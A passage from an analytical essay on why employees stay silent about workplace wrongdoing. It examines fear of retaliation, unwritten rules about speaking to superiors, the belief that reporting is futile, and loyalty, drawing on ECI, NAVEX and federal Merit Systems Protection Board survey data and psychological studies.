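| **Mild fear** | Quick recognition of the situation as dangerous | Weighing of costs and benefits, with the risks exaggerated |

When a director ends a meeting by asking sharply whether anyone objects to shipping a product, an engineer who knows about a failed safety test may freeze before she has made any choice. Another may consciously choose to keep quiet, but do so by matching the scene to his existing belief that people who contradict directors get hurt. Later he may remember this as a careful decision. If so, some of the reasons silent witnesses give in surveys are explanations they constructed afterwards.

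A legal right can hardly influence someone who has frozen in fear. But a person who discovers a fraud usually has days or weeks to weigh the risks and benefits of reporting it, and a legal right can influence that decision. Kish-Gephart and colleagues also describe a habit of silence that develops after repeated frightening episodes and continues without a new threat. An observer can mistake this habit for resignation. Some employees who say in a survey that reporting would change nothing may have stopped speaking up years earlier because they were afraid.

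The researchers trace the fear to two sources, the first of which is evolution. They suggest that humans learn to fear challenging a person of higher status as readily as they learn to fear snakes or heights, because such a challenge risked injury, death or loss of status for their ancestors. Fears of this kind are hard to lose. A kind manager may keep the fear dormant without removing it, and one bad experience with authority can bring it back.

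The other source of this fear is learning, whether from criticism for speaking up, from childhood and schooling, or from stories about colleagues who suffered for it. Such stories often influence people more than their own experience does. Oakley was cautious at GM after what he believed had happened to his predecessor, which fits this account. A company that punishes one person may silence many who only heard about it, and they may remember the story long after the managers involved have left.

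Fear can also come from a boss's general behavior. *Suffering in Silence* links abusive supervision to fear, and that fear to defensive silence. Abusive supervision means sustained hostile behavior toward subordinates, short of physical violence. If a supervisor humiliates people over small errors, they can guess how he would react to whistleblowing even if he never mentions it.

The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test, but one of its cultural predictions is easier to check. Kish-Gephart and colleagues expected people to be more afraid of challenging authority in countries with high power distance, where people accept large inequalities of power. According to Psych Safety, the 33-country study by Knoll and colleagues found that employees in these countries reported more silence out of resignation and concern for others, but no more silence out of fear. That counts against the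 prediction, although country averages are weak evidence of how fear works in an individual.

### Unwritten rules about speaking to superiors

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011), by two of the same researchers, reports four studies of the beliefs employees hold, without questioning them, about when it is risky or inappropriate to speak up to people above them.

The first study used interviews at a large multinational technology company. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that the researchers asked more than 230 employees, from all levels and regions, about times when people had spoken up to someone higher in the company and times when they had not. Employees held back both bad news and ideas for improvement that their managers might have welcomed. The researchers found a small set of shared beliefs behind this caution.

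The second study used a survey to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. The third and fourth turned five of them into questionnaire scales and tested the scales in two ways. The researchers checked that the scales measured something different from related questionnaires, and that they improved predictions of who stayed silent. They passed both tests. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the article, lists the five beliefs, which amount to the following:

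- The boss identifies with current practice, so criticism of the practice will sound like criticism of the boss.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Only the last belief is directly about punishment, while the others resemble rules of good manners. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who write that reluctance to speak sometimes feels less like intense fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness". An employee who feels this way might answer "no" when a survey asks whether she fears retaliation, and still not speak up.

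Some of these beliefs conflict with whistleblower law. Michigan's act protects reports to public bodies, which bypass every boss in the company. The act also covers suspicions, but an employee who believes she needs solid data will wait for proof.

These beliefs are also hard to correct through experience, because an employee who never goes over her boss's head doesn't find out whether he would have minded.

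Detert and Edmondson studied ordinary workplace communication, including helpful suggestions, so their results may not fully apply to crime and serious danger. A person may think it rude to criticize the boss's sales plan but feel obliged to speak up if the boss is stealing. But an accusation of theft embarrasses a boss far more than a suggestion about sales.

### Intended and actual reporting

If fear keeps people silent, those who are more afraid should report less. Most research has tested this by asking people what they would do. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the intention to blow the whistle. Fifty-four percent gave people a hypothetical case, another 32 percent asked for their general views, and only 14 percent asked about past events. Real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich mentions one research team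 that needed four years to contact 127.

A meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran statistically combined 193 correlations from earlier research, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. Studies that ask people what they would do may therefore exaggerate the importance of many factors.

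The evidence in Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis that fear deters people is about intentions. When Oelrich reviews research on fear of retaliation, he cites the meta-analysis only for its finding that people with this fear are less willing to say they would report. He also notes that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran could not find data on both intended and actual reporting for several variables. Their samples came from studies with different designs, and correlations alone cannot show causation.

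Oelrich compared intended and actual reporting in one study. In 2017 he surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies with at least 100 staff in Germany, Russia and China. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. He asked these people whether they had reported it and what they had feared while deciding. He asked the others how likely they would be to report such a crime if they discovered one.

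Fear mattered more in real decisions than in stated intentions. Oelrich measured both fear and reporting on scales from 1 to 5, with real decisions scored as 1 for silence and 5 for a report. Each additional point of fear went with a drop of 0.32 in actual reporting but only 0.08 in intended reporting. Because silence and a report are four points apart, a drop of 0.32 means that the reporting rate was about 8 percentage points lower. Between people with the least and the most fear, the difference would be about 32 percentage points.

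This is the opposite of the general pattern in the meta-analysis, where most factors mattered more for intentions than for real decisions. Fear may be an exception because it is hard to imagine in advance. An employee who fills in a questionnaire about a fictional fraud does not have to face her manager the next morning. But the result was less consistent in Oelrich's other calculations. When he compared only people certain they would report with people certain they would not, fear mattered about as much for intentions as for real decisions.

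His measure of fear also covers more than fear. It averages answers to three questions: whether reporting would have negative consequences on the job, whether the company would keep the reporter's identity confidential, and whether it would investigate the case thoroughly. The last question is about futility, so some of the apparent effect of fear may come from employees who thought nobody would investigate.

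People described their fears after deciding whether to report, so their memories may be inaccurate. Someone who stayed silent has a reason to remember being afraid, and someone who reported and came to no harm may forget the fear. Both errors would make fear look more important to the decision than it was.

The effect of fear may also depend on where the report would go. *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry* (2020) analyzed answers from 471 bank employees in nine organizations. Fear of retaliation was the dominant predictor of external reporting but not of internal reporting. Even for internal reporting, the benefits of trust in a supervisor and other positive attitudes depended on how much employees feared retaliation. *Intention to whistleblow* cites earlier research in which expected retaliation did not necessarily make people less willing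 to report. In one account it describes, the effect depended on factors such as company size and support from supervisors and coworkers.

### How far fear explains silence

If fear of retaliation explains silence, people should report less where retaliation is more common. ECI's surveys do not show this pattern, but several features of the data limit what we can conclude from this.

These surveys measure retaliation as the reporter perceives it. A coworker who seems cold may be busy, and a dull assignment may have been due anyway. Reporters can also miss real retaliation, such as when a manager quietly gives a promotion to someone else. The 49 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low. This matters less for studying why employees stay silent than it would in court, because employees act on what they believe. Once the story spreads, an imagined punishment can frighten colleagues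 as much as a real one.

Fear can lower the measured rate of retaliation, because only people who report misconduct can suffer retaliation for reporting it, and those most at risk may stay silent. Suppose that 100 employees see misconduct, and 50 of them work under managers who would punish any report. If those 50 stay silent and the rest report, a survey will show no retaliation, although half of the witnesses had good reason to be afraid. If 40 of the 50 report anyway, 40 of the 90 people who reported, or 44 percent, will have suffered retaliation.

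Trends over time are also difficult to read because the Ethics & Compliance Initiative changed its retaliation questions for its 2020 survey. It reported in 2018 that the US retaliation rate had doubled from 22 percent in 2013 to 44 percent, and the published figures for 2020 and 2023 are 66 and 49 percent. It warns that its global figures from before 2020 are not comparable with later ones. Its global report now also counts people who experienced retaliation after any of their reports, not just after all of them.

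Between 2020 and 2023, the US retaliation rate fell by 17 points and the reporting rate fell by 7. If employees knew how common retaliation was and adjusted quickly, reporting should have risen. They may have been reacting to what they had seen in earlier years. Frightened employees may also have stopped reporting, which would have lowered both rates.

Employees who work "on the road", for example at clients' offices or changing worksites, are the most striking exception to the simple prediction that people report less where retaliation is more common. In ECI's data for 2023, they had both the highest reporting rate and the highest retaliation rate.

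| Place of work | Witnesses who reported | Reporters who perceived retaliation | Witnesses who reported and perceived retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 59% | 42% | 25% |
| On-site | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| On the road | 78% | 74% | 58% |

Only 261 respondents worked on the road, and the percentages imply that about 114 of them had reported misconduct. That gives the 74 percent figure a margin of error of roughly 8 points, too little to explain the 28-point gap from on-site staff. Workers on the road also had the highest rates in 2020, when 85 percent of those who witnessed misconduct reported it and 84 percent of those reporters perceived retaliation. Among countries in the 2018 release, India had both the highest reporting rate, 82 percent, and the highest retaliation rate, 74 percent.

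ECI concludes that retaliation rates rise and fall with reporting rates. The retaliation rate is the percentage of reporters who experience retaliation, so it need not rise when more people report. It could rise if the same people each made more reports. If every report carried a 30 percent chance of retaliation, someone who made three reports would have a 66 percent chance of experiencing it at least once. Past ECI research also found that employees who took a report to more places were more likely to suffer retaliation.

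Other explanations are possible. Employees on the road may see worse misconduct, which people are more willing to report and wrongdoers have more reason to cover up. These employees were about twice as likely as on-site staff to feel pressure to compromise standards (32 percent compared with 17 percent). They may also care less about cold treatment from colleagues they rarely meet. Another possibility is that some members of online panels tend to answer "yes" to everything. They would say that they saw misconduct, reported it and faced retaliation, so a small group containing many of them would have high rates on all three questions.

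More than three-quarters of witnesses on the road reported what they saw, although most of those who reported perceived retaliation. A high rate of retaliation is therefore not enough to keep most witnesses silent. The figures do not rule out an effect of fear on individuals, because employees on the road might have reported even more if they had felt safe. Elsewhere in its US data, ECI compared six signs of an effective ethics program and found that reporting was most closely tied to employees being able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

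Oelrich's survey also suggests that reporting can increase without fear going down. Employees whose companies had more compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training, were more likely to have reported the crime they suspected, but they were no less afraid.

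## The belief that reporting will change nothing

An employee with nothing to fear from reporting wrongdoing may still not do it because they expect it to change nothing. Suppose a purchasing clerk at a hospital discovers that a supplier is billing for equipment that never arrives. She trusts the hospital's reporting website to keep her anonymous. But she knows that two colleagues complained about the same supplier last year and that the finance director renewed its contract anyway. She decides that filling in the form would waste an evening, so she doesn't report the supplier.

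The clerk holds a futility belief, the expectation that a report will change nothing. A coworker might expect the hospital to act but fear that his manager would find out who had reported. Guaranteed anonymity would remove his reason for silence but not hers. Real witnesses are harder to classify because the same person can have both reasons. Even a slight fear is enough to silence someone who expects no benefit from a report. Silent witnesses in Gallup's survey cited the two reasons about equally often.

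### Where the belief comes from

Federal employees who saw wrongdoing but did not report it mostly doubted their managers' willingness to act rather than their ability. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1992 survey, 59 percent of these employees thought that nobody would correct the activity, but only 10 percent thought that nobody could.

Some employees have seen earlier reports fail. One respondent told the Board that when he or she reported waste, managers typically answered, "We'll correct it next time," although the next time had already come twice. After repeated failures to influence a situation, people can stop trying, even when a new attempt might succeed. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. In two experiments with 654 participants in total, people who had repeatedly spoken up without effect made less use of new chances to speak and felt increasingly helpless.

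Others believe that the managers who would receive the report ordered the wrongdoing or tolerate it. Another respondent had seen wasteful and improper activities but had not told supervisors, who seemed to know already and to have chosen to do nothing. Employees in this position can report outside the chain of command, but few witnesses did so in 1992. Six percent told their agency's inspector general, who investigates fraud and waste, and fewer than 1 percent told the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that accepts disclosures from federal employees.

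Employees may also come to believe that reporting changes nothing when their employer acted on a report but they could not tell. Privacy law or a criminal investigation may prevent managers from describing what they did, as the Board acknowledged in 2011. The response may also be hard to see. According to the *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems to employers, training and discipline made up a larger share of responses in 2025 than the year before. In several major categories of misconduct, fewer cases ended with someone leaving the company. NAVEX points out that coworkers notice training and discipline less than a dismissal. If a salesman who falsified his expenses gets a written warning and is back at his desk on Monday, the colleague who reported him may conclude that nobody investigated.

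Anonymous reporters are especially likely to miss the outcome, because the investigator can't phone them. They have to return to the reporting system to answer questions or read a reply. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, reporters returned for only 31 percent of anonymous reports.

### What federal employees said would lead them to report

In 1992 and 2010, the Board asked all respondents, including those who had seen no wrongdoing, how important various considerations would be in encouraging them to report an illegal or wasteful activity.

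| Consideration | "Very important", 1992 | "Very important", 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| The activity might endanger lives | 96% | 91% |
| It carries a serious cost to the government | 67% | 60% |
| Someone would correct the activity | 69% | 57% |
| The employee would have protection from reprisal | 69% | 59% |
| The recipient would keep the employee's identity confidential | 55% | 53% |
| The wrongdoers would face punishment | 48% | 38% |
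| Management would recognize the good deed | 22% | 17% |
| The employee could receive a cash award | 10% | 7% |

Correction and protection were almost equally important to employees in both years. The percentages may be lower in 2010 only because that year's questionnaire offered five answers instead of three. Employees cared more about correcting wrongdoing than about punishing anyone for it. An employer that quietly fixes a problem may therefore satisfy many of the employees who reported it, as long as they learn that it was fixed.

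In its report to the President and Congress, the Board concluded from the 2010 answers that whether an agency would act mattered more to employees than any fear of unpleasant consequences. Ninety percent had rated correcting the wrongdoing as very or somewhat important, compared with 62 percent for protection from reprisal.

The 62 percent figure is probably a mistake. The published answers about protection add up to only 77 percent, while those about every other consideration add up to about 100. The share who called protection "somewhat important" is listed as 2.5 percent, compared with 24 percent in 1992. If the missing 23 points belong there, about 85 percent of employees considered protection important, and the gap between the shares who considered correction and protection important shrinks from 28 points to 5.

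Answers to a second question in the 2010 survey, about what would affect employees' decisions if they saw wrongdoing the next day, give the Board's conclusion some support. Fifty-four percent said that the belief that nobody would stop the wrongdoing would matter to some or a great extent, compared with 37 percent for fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal and 39 percent for fear of other retaliation. But this questionnaire also split fear into about ten items, so the share who would worry about at least one of them could easily exceed 54 percent.

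The most common concern, at 74 percent, was whether the employee had enough proof. This concern overlaps with the belief that reporting is futile, because a reluctant manager can use weak evidence as a reason to do nothing.

In 1992, 72 percent of employees said that a cash award was not an important reason to report, and the Board saw little support for the idea that rewards would bring in many more reports. People may understate their interest in money when saving lives is another possible answer, and all the ratings were about a hypothetical case.

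### Does futility predict silence?

Research on ordinary workplace communication complicates the idea that employees stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan's meta-analysis of 162 papers, *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, compared how much two beliefs contributed to predicting voice (speaking up) and silence. The beliefs were perceived impact, which is the sense that speaking up will make a difference and so the opposite of futility, and psychological safety. The analysis covered more than 50,000 respondents for voice and about 12,500 for silence.

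| Behavior | Contribution of perceived impact | Contribution of psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the variation that the analysis could predict, not of all the differences between people. If the analysis predicted a fifth of the differences in silence, for example, perceived impact would account for only about 2 percent of the total.

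Sherf and colleagues explain the pattern with two motivational systems from personality research. The behavioral activation system drives people toward rewards, and the behavioral inhibition system makes them avoid threats. Speaking up is an attempt to achieve something, so it depends on whether success seems likely, whereas people withhold concerns to avoid harm, so withholding depends on whether speaking seems dangerous. Even a warning about a risk counts as an attempt to achieve something, because the speaker accepts personal danger to protect the group.

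They then surveyed employees repeatedly over six months and found the same pattern, both in people's averages and from month to month. Neither speaking up nor staying silent predicted employees' later beliefs about the impact or safety of speaking up, which makes it less likely that people first keep quiet and then adjust their beliefs to match.

Futility is among the most common reasons that silent witnesses give, yet perceived impact predicted silence much less well than it should have if futility were a main cause. This may be because the two kinds of research measure different things. The questionnaires in the meta-analysis ask how much a person generally speaks up and how much she generally withholds. The Board's surveys count a witness as silent if she didn't raise a particular issue, such as one false invoice, even if she felt free to raise it but saw no point.

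Another meta-analysis, *When Is Silence Golden*, likewise found that psychological safety and similar factors mattered most for silence, but its results varied with the form of silence. An average that combines people who are afraid with people who have given up could make futility look unimportant, even if it explains most of the silence in the second group.

These two results may not apply to wrongdoing, which the standard questionnaires don't cover. Fear may matter even more when employees report wrongdoing, because accusing someone of fraud is riskier than suggesting a schedule change. But most people would consider a fraud report that changes nothing a much greater failure than a rejected suggestion.

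### How often employers confirm reports

Data from reporting systems give a rough idea of how often employees are right to believe that reporting will change nothing. NAVEX's figures for 2025 cover 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees. At the median organization, investigators substantiated (found correct or partly correct) 44 percent of allegations. The share of substantiated cases in which the employer took no action was the lowest in five years.

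Employees who expect nothing to happen are therefore wrong in many cases, but substantiation rates vary widely between organizations. The middle half substantiated between 28 and 62 percent of allegations, and a tenth substantiated 8 percent or less. An employee at one of the latter could be right to expect very little. Rates also vary with the subject of the report.

| Subject of report, 2025 | Substantiated | Anonymous |
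|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% | 7% |
| Data privacy | 74% | 8% |
| Misuse of company assets | 74% | 21% |
| Health and safety | 64% | 30% |
| Accounting and financial reporting | 46% | 29% |
| Harassment | 45% | 41% |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 32% | 40% |
| Retaliation | 16% | 31% |

Reports of retaliation fared worst, with investigators confirming only about one in six. Some of the others were presumably mistaken, but informal retaliation also leaves little evidence. An employee who suffers retaliation for a first report and then reports the retaliation will probably be told that the company found no violation. Colleagues who hear of this have good reason to fear retaliation and to doubt that reporting will change anything.

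Organizations also substantiate anonymous reports less often. The median organization substantiated 34 percent of them, compared with 50 percent of reports from people who gave their names. Anonymity may make a report harder to investigate, since an investigator who cannot question the reporter may never learn which invoices to check. Part of the gap probably comes from the subject matter, because people rarely report data breaches or imminent threats anonymously, and these are among the reports that investigators confirm most often. If anonymity does weaken a report, the safest way to report wrongdoing is also less likely to change anything.

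These figures probably make reporting look more effective than it is. The substantiation rate leaves out cases that investigators closed for insufficient information. Suppose that of 100 allegations, an employer confirms 35, rejects 45 and closes 20 for lack of information. Its substantiation rate is 35 out of 80, or 44 percent, although it confirmed only 35 percent of the allegations. An employer can also confirm an allegation without correcting the problem, for example by sending a manager who bullies his staff on a course and changing nothing else.

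The employer also decides whether a report about its own conduct is substantiated. If senior managers ordered the wrongdoing and steer the investigation, a true report can be recorded as unsubstantiated. NAVEX's customers chose to buy a reporting system, and its analysis excludes organizations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, which removes some small organizations and any where employees had almost entirely given up on reporting. About 82 percent of the reports came from North America. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in showing that reporting systems work.

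Data on reports, however complete, cannot show what would have happened if employees had raised the concerns they kept to themselves. Employees who expect their employer to ignore a report may be right about that employer. Or they may be too pessimistic because they know only about the reports that failed, as the successful ones ended confidentially. Comparing employees' expectations with the outcomes of reports at the same company would help to show which is more common.

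### Whether futility is an excuse for fear

Saying "nothing would be done" is more comfortable than saying "I was afraid," because it blames management, whereas admitting fear may sound like cowardice. Some employees who say in surveys that a report would have been useless may therefore be hiding fear, perhaps even from themselves. If so, surveys overstate futility as a reason for silence and understate fear, and better protection could persuade more people to report than the answers suggest.

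The findings on ordinary workplace silence fit this suspicion, since psychological safety predicted silence far better than perceived impact did. A result from the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1983 survey of federal employees also fits. Among witnesses with at least 30 years of service, 42 percent reported what they had seen, compared with no more than 31 percent in any group with shorter service. The Board suggested that many of the long-serving employees could retire and so had less to fear. But they may also have known whom to tell and expected people to listen, in which case their greater confidence that reporting would work explains the difference as much as their lower fear does.

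Many silent witnesses do admit to fear, and the Board's surveys let people choose several reasons, so nobody had to pick futility instead. Respondents' answers about their managers are also hard to explain as excuses. An employee who wanted a reason for silence that blamed no one could have said that nobody could fix the problem. Yet in 1992 six times as many said their managers were unwilling to act.

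In the 14 agencies that the Board surveyed in both 1980 and 1983, the share of silent witnesses who considered reporting too great a risk rose from 20 to 37 percent, while the share who thought that nobody would correct the activity stayed at 53 percent. If witnesses cited futility mainly to hide their fear, both shares should have risen.

This comparison is only suggestive. Only about 324 silent witnesses from those agencies answered in 1983, and the questionnaire had changed. The share who considered the matter too unimportant to report fell from 12 percent to 1 percent, so the cases may have been more serious and therefore more dangerous to report. The rise could also mean that employees had become more willing to admit a fear they already felt.

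The six-month study by Sherf and colleagues offers better evidence on whether the belief or the silence comes first. If people decided that speaking up was futile to excuse their silence, those who withheld more in one month should have reported less faith in speaking up afterwards, and they did not. That counts against the excuse theory for everyday concerns, but the finding may not extend to crimes, because someone who has kept quiet about a crime has much more to justify.

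Employees often doubt that anonymous channels will protect them, and with reason. One inspector general told the Board that wrongdoers can frequently work out from circumstantial evidence who made a disclosure. A witness who ignores an anonymous hotline may therefore still be afraid, so the decision not to use it does not show that the witness thought reporting would change nothing.

An employer could run a better test by first asking employees about both beliefs and then making different changes in different offices. Some offices would get a reporting channel that staff had good reason to trust, others would get regular news of what the company had done about past reports, and some would get both or neither. If employees often use futility as an excuse, a safe channel alone should bring in reports from many who had called reporting pointless. If they meant what they said, most of them should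 respond only to news that the company had acted. The test would be imperfect, because that news might also reassure employees that the company supports people who report.

Even this experiment could misclassify people who first kept quiet out of fear and now sincerely believe that reporting is useless, because a safe channel would not change that belief.

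## Loyalty to colleagues and identification with the organization

An employee who trusts the law to protect her and her employer to act on a report may still keep quiet because the report would harm others. Anti-retaliation laws protect the person who reports wrongdoing, but not the friend who loses his job or the charity that loses its donors as a result. A responsive employer can even make silence more likely, because the friend will suffer only if managers act.

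Few employees who witness wrongdoing and stay silent cite loyalty as a reason. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1992 survey of federal employees, only one in ten did. But people may underestimate how much loyalty influences them. Attachment to an organization can also encourage reporting, since someone who cares about it has a reason to stop wrongdoing there.

### Three kinds of attachment

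"Loyalty" can mean several things that researchers often combine. Personal loyalty is attachment to particular people, such as a friend or a mentor. Organizational identification means that a person sees membership as part of who they are, so the organization's disgrace feels like their own. Commitment to purpose is attachment to what the organization is for, such as curing patients, and it can continue after the person leaves the job.

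Suppose an engineer at a charity that drills village wells discovers that her closest friend there made up arsenic test results for a dozen wells.

| Attachment | Whom she wants to protect | What she is inclined to do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loyalty | Her friend | Say nothing, or urge him to test the wells now |
| Organizational identification | The charity | Tell the director, but not donors or newspapers |
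| Commitment to purpose | The villagers | Tell whoever can close the wells fastest, including the health ministry |

With different facts, the same attachments could make her favor disclosure. If the director had invented the results and was blaming her friend, loyalty to that friend would be a reason to speak up. If a newspaper was about to publish the story anyway, her identification with the charity might lead her to think it should confess first.

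Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowing can be a choice between loyalty to smaller groups and loyalty to larger ones, and that the decision depends on how abstractly the witness thinks about the situation. They suggest that organizations could make reporting easier by drawing attention to the larger groups that employees belong to.

These attachments are harder to separate in questionnaires. Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), in *Blind loyalty?*, argue that loyalty includes a sense of moral duty that identification lacks, since a person can identify with a group without believing it is right to act in its interest. But when they measured both in college fraternity members, the correlation was 0.14 in one study and 0.67 in another that used a different loyalty questionnaire. A study of "loyalty" may therefore largely measure identification or hardly measure it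 at all.

### Loyalty to the wrongdoer

The clearest evidence on personal loyalty comes from *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* by Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013). They argue that a witness must choose between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which requires favoring one's own people. They tested this in five studies of people who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

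| Study | People | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | Measured how far each person valued fairness over loyalty | People who favored fairness were more willing to report (correlation 0.28) |
| 2a | 142 | Had people write essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse | Willingness to report: 4.98 after fairness essays, 4.47 after loyalty essays |
| 2b | 151 | Repeated 2a, but presented the essays and the questions as separate studies | Willingness to report: 4.67 and 4.30 |
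| 3 | 135 | Asked people to recall reporting someone they knew, or deciding not to | Those who reported mainly cited fairness, and the others mainly cited loyalty |
| 4 | 157 | Had people write about fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then showed them a worker's sloppy typing | Willingness to report: 4.36 and 3.72 |

The essays shifted willingness to report, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, by 0.36 to 0.47 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

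In the first three studies, participants rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. They rated each offense as if committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close relative. The relationship made a large difference. In Study 2a, average willingness to report fell from 5.42 for strangers to 4.00 for relatives. The essays had the largest effect when the offender was close to the participant. Willingness to report a relative was 4.44 after an essay about fairness and 3.56 after one about loyalty, but the essays had no detectable effect on willingness to report strangers.

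Every participant in these experiments wrote about either fairness or loyalty, so the results cannot show whether thinking about loyalty made people less willing to report or thinking about fairness made them more willing. In Study 1, the balance between the ratings of fairness and loyalty predicted willingness to report, but neither rating clearly did so on its own.

Study 3 covered real decisions about whether to report someone. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who had reported someone rated fairness at 7.98 as a motive and loyalty at 4.72. People who had not reported rated loyalty at 7.55 and fairness at 4.51. Both groups explained their decisions after the fact, and those who had not reported may have emphasized loyalty because it is a flattering reason for doing nothing.

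Study 4 came closest to observing a report as it happened. Participants saw poor work that supposedly came from the previous participant. The researchers then asked them whether to block that worker from future studies and whether the worker had broken any rules. A real witness usually has to raise the matter without being asked. The participants also had no relationship with the worker beyond using the same website.

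Personal loyalty may extend to people the witness hardly knows. Gaskell, in *Can Loyalty Blind Us To Unethical Behavior?*, describes Cornell University research on how loyalty to a friend can lead people to support the friend's associates, even despite accusations of unethical behavior. If so, a popular manager's friends could protect a wrongdoer because he or she is the manager's associate, even if they have never worked with that person.

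In some groups, loyalty to colleagues becomes a code of silence, an unwritten rule against reporting one another. Hildreth and colleagues give police forces, the military and street gangs as examples. Police officers may depend on a partner's help in a fight or a shooting, so they have strong reasons to want colleagues they can trust. Hidden Brain's *When Doing Right Feels Wrong* tells the story of a Detroit officer who had to choose between people he loved and his oath to serve the community.

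A code of silence protects even colleagues whom an officer dislikes, and officers can enforce it by shutting out anyone who breaks it. Some officers may follow the code out of affection and others because they fear this informal retaliation. Both motives would produce the same silence, so a widespread code is not in itself evidence of widespread loyalty.

### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

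Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, tested the trade-off on people who had seen wrongdoing at work by reanalyzing the Board's 2010 survey of federal employees. Of the 3,677 observers of illegal or wasteful activity who answered the question about reporting, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a journalist. Another 1,312 had not, and 601 had told only relatives, friends, coworkers or an unspecified recipient. Counting only the first group as having reported, the reporting rate was 48 percent.

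The researchers left out the 601 and compared the reporters with those who had not reported at all. They grouped related survey questions into 14 factors, then estimated how each factor related to reporting while holding the other 13 constant. The table gives the change in the odds of reporting for each additional point on a factor's scale, which ran from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

| Factor | Change in the odds of reporting |
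|---|---|
| Concern for others | +32% |
| Understanding of the agencies that handle reports | +16% |
| Belief that the organization is fair | +13% |
| Loyalty | −12% |
| Importance of anonymity and protection from reprisal | −15% |
| Doubts about the evidence or seriousness | −17% |
| Fear of reprisal | No detectable change |

In this comparison, 57 percent of witnesses had reported. For a witness with a 57 percent chance of reporting, one more point of loyalty would lower that chance to about 54 percent, and one more point of concern for others would raise it to about 64 percent.

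Dungan and colleagues conclude that moral concerns were somewhat more strongly associated with reporting than organizational factors were. This is true of concern for others, but loyalty was only about as strongly associated with reporting as a belief that the organization was fair or an understanding of where reports go. The association with loyalty was no longer statistically significant when the researchers also accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

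The loyalty factor combines attachment to coworkers and the agency with something close to fear. It averages five worries that a report might get someone into trouble, harm the agency's reputation, set off other investigations, damage relationships with coworkers, or make the employee look disloyal. An employee who worries about looking disloyal may be thinking mainly of how colleagues would treat her. This overlap may help explain why the separate measure of fear was not associated with reporting, although fear was associated with reporting in Oelrich's survey of private-sector employees.

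Concern for others, by contrast, is largely commitment to the agency's purpose. Three of its five statements are about serving the public or making a difference in society, which is the purpose of a government agency. The other two are about defending people's rights and making sacrifices for the agency. If this reading is right, the attachment most closely associated with reporting encouraged it.

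These employees answered the questions after deciding whether to report, so those who had reported may have come to see themselves as public-spirited afterwards. To reduce this problem, the researchers surveyed 150 workers who did not know that whistleblowing was the subject. The workers answered one question on each factor before rating how likely they were to report wrongdoing. More loyal workers tended to be less willing to report, and workers with more concern for others tended to be more willing. The other 12 factors had no clear association with willingness to report.

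Those answers were about intentions, so they may exaggerate the importance of loyalty. In the federal survey, loyalty was the strongest predictor of whether witnesses said they would report in future, but a much weaker predictor of whether they had reported what they saw.

The 150 workers also rated how important each factor would be to someone at their organization deciding whether to report. They ranked concern for others ninth of the 14 and loyalty eleventh. Fear of reprisal and protection from it were both in the top three. If employees misjudge their own motives in the same way, silent witnesses who give their reasons in surveys will understate loyalty and overstate fear.

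### Wrongdoing for the organization's sake

Identifying with an organization can lead employees to take part in wrongdoing as well as keep quiet about it. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) examines unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their employer. For example, an engineer might leave a failed test out of a report to a regulator so that a product can go on sale. She would be doing wrong for the company's sake and also withholding a concern from people who could act on it.

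Umphress and colleagues expected employees who identified strongly with their organization to act unethically for its benefit more often. In two field studies, the effect of identification depended on whether employees also believed strongly in returning favors. For example, an engineer whose company paid for her degree may see covering up a failed test as a way to repay the company.

*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a theoretical article by Umphress and Bingham, proposes that such people overlook the moral side of their actions, a process called neutralization. The engineer might tell herself that she was only keeping the report short. If she believes this, she will see nothing to report. Surveys of witnesses will therefore miss her silence, and legal protection will seem irrelevant to her.

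*Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harm that strong identification can do, describes an extreme form in which a person relies almost entirely on membership of the organization to meet their needs. Such a person may suppress feelings of dissent and support unethical behavior. Fraud can occur even in companies that profess an inspiring mission and strong values. According to BYU News, Bingham called Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, a "high-mission, strong-values organization". This single example does not show that Enron's mission contributed to the fraud.

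### Loyalty as a reason to speak

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman made the best-known case that loyalty leads people to speak up. People who dislike what an organization is doing can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, including by public protest, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first. If they also leave first, the organization loses the critics who might have made it improve. Loyalty makes leaving painful, so it keeps these people inside long enough to complain. The chance that they will eventually leave gives managers a reason to listen.

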